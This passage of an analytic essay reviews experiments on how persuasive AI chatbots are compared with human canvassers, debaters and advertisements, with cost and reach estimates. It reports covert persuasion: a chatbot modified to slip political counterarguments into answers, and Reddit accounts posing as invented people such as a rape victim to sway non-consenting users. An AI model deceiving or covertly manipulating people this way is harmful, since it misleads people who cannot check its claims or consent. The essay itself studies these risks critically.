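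In the revised paper, people who talked to the AI gave an estimated 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 15 pence, than people who talked to a canvasser. The estimate in the first version was 10.8 points. The donations were real money, but the amounts were very small and participants had only just received the money from the researchers. It is not yet known whether the AI would also do better at winning monthly donations, which matter far more to a charity.

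In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, about ten months after the experiments with crowd workers and debaters and about five months after the one with canvassers. The AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they donated.

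In the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, by comparison, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. The fall to about 15 percent over five to ten months suggests that most of a single conversation's effect fades within a year. The follow-up was not preregistered and covers only the people who chose to answer again.

### Why 2023 looked closer

In 2023 the consultants and GPT-4 wrote messages of nearly equal length. Neither side could reply, and readers never saw how long a message had taken to write. If an AI's main advantage is the amount of relevant information it can deliver in the time available, this design removed most of that advantage. Equal length may therefore help explain why GPT-4 and the consultants performed so similarly on left-leaning messages. The model-size study is consistent with this explanation, since its human and AI messages were also about equally long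 and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

This is an inference from separate experiments, some on single messages and others on live conversations. A debater held to the same length as an AI still has to answer within a minute or two, whereas a consultant had time to revise a single message. Length cannot explain GPT-4's lead on right-leaning messages, where it wrote slightly fewer words than the consultants. Counting the factual claims in the 2023 messages would be a simple way to test part of the idea.

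*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders, which seems at first to contradict the 2026 results. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, range −0.05 to 0.09). If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point in the AI's favour.

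The seven studies do not include the 2023 experiment, so the estimate neither tests nor summarizes its result. The experiment was already available as a preprint, and its title contains the words Hölbling and colleagues searched for. They rejected 38 studies because of their methods and four for missing statistics, and the experiment may have been among these.

Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, before any of the contests with debaters and canvassers. Five of the 12 comparisons they pooled used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used single messages. The results also varied much more between studies than chance would produce, so an average near zero can include large wins and losses. When they considered model, format and topic together, AI did relatively better in conversations than in single messages, which agrees with the later experiments. But in the same analysis GPT-3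 and GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4, which suggests that 12 comparisons are too few to separate the effects of model, format and topic.

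## What the findings mean for large persuasion campaigns

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues inferred from GPT-4's performance in 2023 that if a publicly available model writes as persuasively as consultants do, established parties have a reason to adopt it, as do fringe groups without their own experts. By the 2026 midterm elections, some major-party candidates were using AI, though for text conversations rather than single messages. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of American campaigns had chatbots text voters, in some cases to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in a difficult race in West Virginia, was among the candidates using AI, although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

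A model that matches a consultant makes messages cheaper and faster to write, so a campaign can have as many as it wants. It doesn't change who reads them, how long their effect lasts or what the other side says. Writing is also a small part of a campaign's costs. Campaign practitioners estimated that showing an unskippable YouTube advertisement a thousand times cost about $50 in the 2024 election. At that price, showing one to 42 million people, YouTube's estimate of what a month-long campaign can reach, would cost about $2.1 million. Saving a writer's fee matters little by comparison, unless the campaign uses the model to write and test many versions.

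Opposing campaigns can use the same models. No rival campaign answered GPT-4's messages in 2023, but voters in a contested election hear from both sides, and if both are equally persuasive, their effects may largely cancel out.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Campaigns spend heavily on video, so a video advertisement is a more realistic human baseline than a consultant's 200-word text. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with advertisements in two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans.

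In the first experiment, in December 2024, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate for college. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Both treatments raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

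The second experiment used 30- to 60-second advertisements, a newer Claude model and three issues: immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements again changed the share of supporters by almost exactly the same amount. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better (by 0.059 points, P = 0.018).

Newer models did better than that. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. In August 2025, conversations with four of these models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short advertisement, and each of the four outperformed the advertisement.

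The only direct comparison between chatbots and an advertisement covers one issue and four models, so the evidence for a general claim about advertising is weaker than the sample size suggests. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le took the advertisement's effect from the 2025 study instead and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Their second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 but included no advertisement.

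The advertisement shifted answers to the tuition question in August 2025 about as much as the teacher's video had eight months earlier, so the difference between the studies is probably due to the chatbots. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute it to more capable models. But the newer chatbots also wrote far more, a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 258 in December 2024, and their instructions were different. The earlier chatbots followed guidelines from door-to-door canvassing, such as listening actively and building rapport, while the newer ones were told either simply to persuade or to persuade with information. The studies cannot separate the effects of these three changes.

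The extra words fit the idea that an AI persuades by making many claims. The results of instructing it to use information fit less well. That instruction was the best of eight strategies in the British conversations, but in August 2025 it brought no overall gain, and it lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign that copied the best instructions from one study could therefore do worse with a different model.

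### What it costs to persuade someone

People in these experiments had to watch the video or talk to the chatbot. Outside a survey, a campaign first has to get people's attention, and Chen and colleagues are unusual in having worked out what that costs. They paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 reward, and also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

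| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends almost entirely on the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video seen in ordinary life has 1 percent of the effect it had in the experiment, while a chatbot keeps 100 percent. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the video's effect would remain. The lowest answer was 1 percent, and the median was 14 percent. At the median, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, much less than any of the chatbots.

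Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, which is a fair reason to go below the median. They also acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people recruited through Meta. We can't tell from these estimates which method is cheaper.

### How reach limits the effect

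The Meta invitation with the $1 reward also provides a measured figure for how many people engage. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two statements to the chatbot, or 0.9 percent. Suppose a campaign showed the same invitation to a million people, and the conversations worked as well as those in the first experiment:

people approached × share who engage × immediate effect × share that lasts

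1,000,000 × (73 / 8,253) × 0.13 × (5 / 13) ≈ 440 people.

About 8,800 of the million people would have a conversation. Among them, the policy would have 1,150 more supporters straight afterwards and 440 more five weeks later. If only 15 percent of the initial effect lasted, roughly the share that remained five to ten months after the 2026 contests with expert persuaders, the policy would have about 170 more supporters.

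A chatbot that was 50 percent more persuasive would raise the figure from 440 to 660. The campaign would get the same gain by getting 1.3 percent of people to talk instead of 0.9 percent. When so few people reply, improving the invitation may help as much as making the model much more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the people in such estimates "votes". They measured support for a policy, and someone can come to support cheaper tuition for undocumented immigrants and still vote for the same party as before. Points on a 0 to 100 scale are an even poorer measure of votes. Even among Democrats who in 2023 read GPT-4's case that elections are rigged, the average response was still well on the side of disagreement.

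Some experiments have measured outcomes closer to voting. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes one from *Nature* in which people talked to an AI that supported a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements did, but Chen, Kalla and Le point out that the advertisements' effects came from earlier studies with different participants. A stated preference can also change again before election day.

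### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to start conversations, because people already use the chatbot. It could have the chatbot slip political arguments into its answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people with a chatbot they had built.

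Researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot modified to covertly argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used the unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

The covert version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The covert effect may well be zero, because if the groups were of equal size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier opinions.

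The open conversation substantially changed the views of people from the same pool, so stubborn participants cannot explain the weak result. Velez and colleagues emphasise exposure, because a survey experiment puts people into a political argument by design and a chatbot can't force its users into one. They conclude that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. People may also ignore a passing remark in an answer to another question. It would help to know which explanation matters more, because an operator could make a chatbot raise a topic more often but would find it harder to make a hint as persuasive as an open argument.

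The experiment covered one policy per person and one private chatbot. It did not test a chatbot that brings up politics on its own, one that leans the same way on every subject for years, or mass posting under false identities, which would reach people who hadn't asked the AI anything.

### Invented people on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts with false identities to try to persuade real people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. Replies that the AI had personalised for the user did best.

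In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. OpenAI's contractors had rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile in an internal test. In this case a model seemed to do better on the forum than in a company's evaluation, although a contractor's rating and a delta measure different things.

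The Reddit accounts took role-play much further than the 2023 study, in which GPT-4 could not reveal a party and the role added almost nothing. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may credit such speakers with experience or expertise they cannot check. But the published totals do not show how much the invented identities contributed, because they don't compare the same arguments with and without those identities.

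The forum was also a favourable setting for persuasion because its users ask for counterarguments. A delta can mean that a comment seriously challenged a view without reversing it. Nobody checked later whether these users still held their new opinions, so the 137 deltas cannot be counted as lasting changes of mind in the reach calculation.

The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites as motivation expert warnings that malicious actors could use AI to deceive the public on an unprecedented scale. To study that danger, the researchers deceived users of the forum, who had not agreed to take part. Some users discussed painful subjects with a program that claimed to have suffered the same things or to be a professional. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since people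 who use AI to manipulate others won't ask for consent either.

### AI in influence operations

Documented operations by governments and other covert actors look far less successful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reviews OpenAI's reports since 2024 on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report graded five operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

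Tadepalli adds a more recent case. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that the accounts changed any minds but has no measurement of their effect.

These cases resemble the Russian campaign of 2016, which had plenty of posts and no measurable effect on attitudes. AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but a shortage of posts was never the main difficulty. Still, these cases are a biased sample, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own service, and an operation that passes for ordinary users is less likely to get caught. An operator can also run an open model that no company monitors.

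### Do the laboratory effects carry over?

Simon, Tadepalli and Linch all accept that AI persuades well in experiments but doubt that it has had much effect outside them. Simon thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli adds that participants in the experiments volunteer for a long conversation and may not hold their views very strongly.

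Campaigns' own figures support the point that voters' attention is hard to get. Tadepalli reports that one campaign got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters its chatbots texted. Between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most 34 of every 10,000 voters texted. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives a similar reply rate from another source, with 2.5 million texts leading to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 percent. Campaigns may still find the bots useful because they record what each voter wants, which the campaign can use in later messages.

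The people who don't reply may matter as well. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes an experiment in the United States and Britain on how people judge such outreach, with penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. If a text annoys even a few of the 98 percent who ignore it, the campaign could lose more goodwill than its conversations gain.

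Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of it. Successful late persuasion should have helped Republicans beat their polls, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. However, the experiments tested conversations rather than AI-generated videos, and polls miss for many reasons. The midterms are evidence against a huge effect, but an effect of a few hundred people per million would be too small to detect in any election result.

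Linch's best guess is that AI is currently between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, which is lower than the experiments suggest. His definition of persuasion is much broader than the one used in the experiments, since it includes building relationships, capturing attention and spreading new ideologies. He also gives more weight to his general impression of AI's impact than to the limited experimental evidence, and says he is moderately uncertain.

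In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the revised paper on the debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) worry more about who controls the technology. The companies, campaigns and states with the most money could get the best systems first and use them in place of professional persuaders. If everyone had equal access, power could instead flow to the companies that build the models, which decide what positions their models will argue for.

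The researchers also suggest that cheap persuasion could help a small charity or local campaign compete with richer rivals, and that people might learn from the facts presented to them. Their data give reason to doubt that people would learn much this way. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

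Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the case about reach. They note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure, and that it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in conversation outside a paid survey. A wealthy campaign can buy more exposure but still has to win each person's attention, which the owner of a popular chatbot already has. Velez and colleagues estimated a 1-point covert effect, though their estimate is also compatible with no effect. If the effect is real and held for 10 million users, it would amount to 100,000 people, more than the 57,000 that Chen and colleagues expect from showing their Meta invitation to 130 million Americans.
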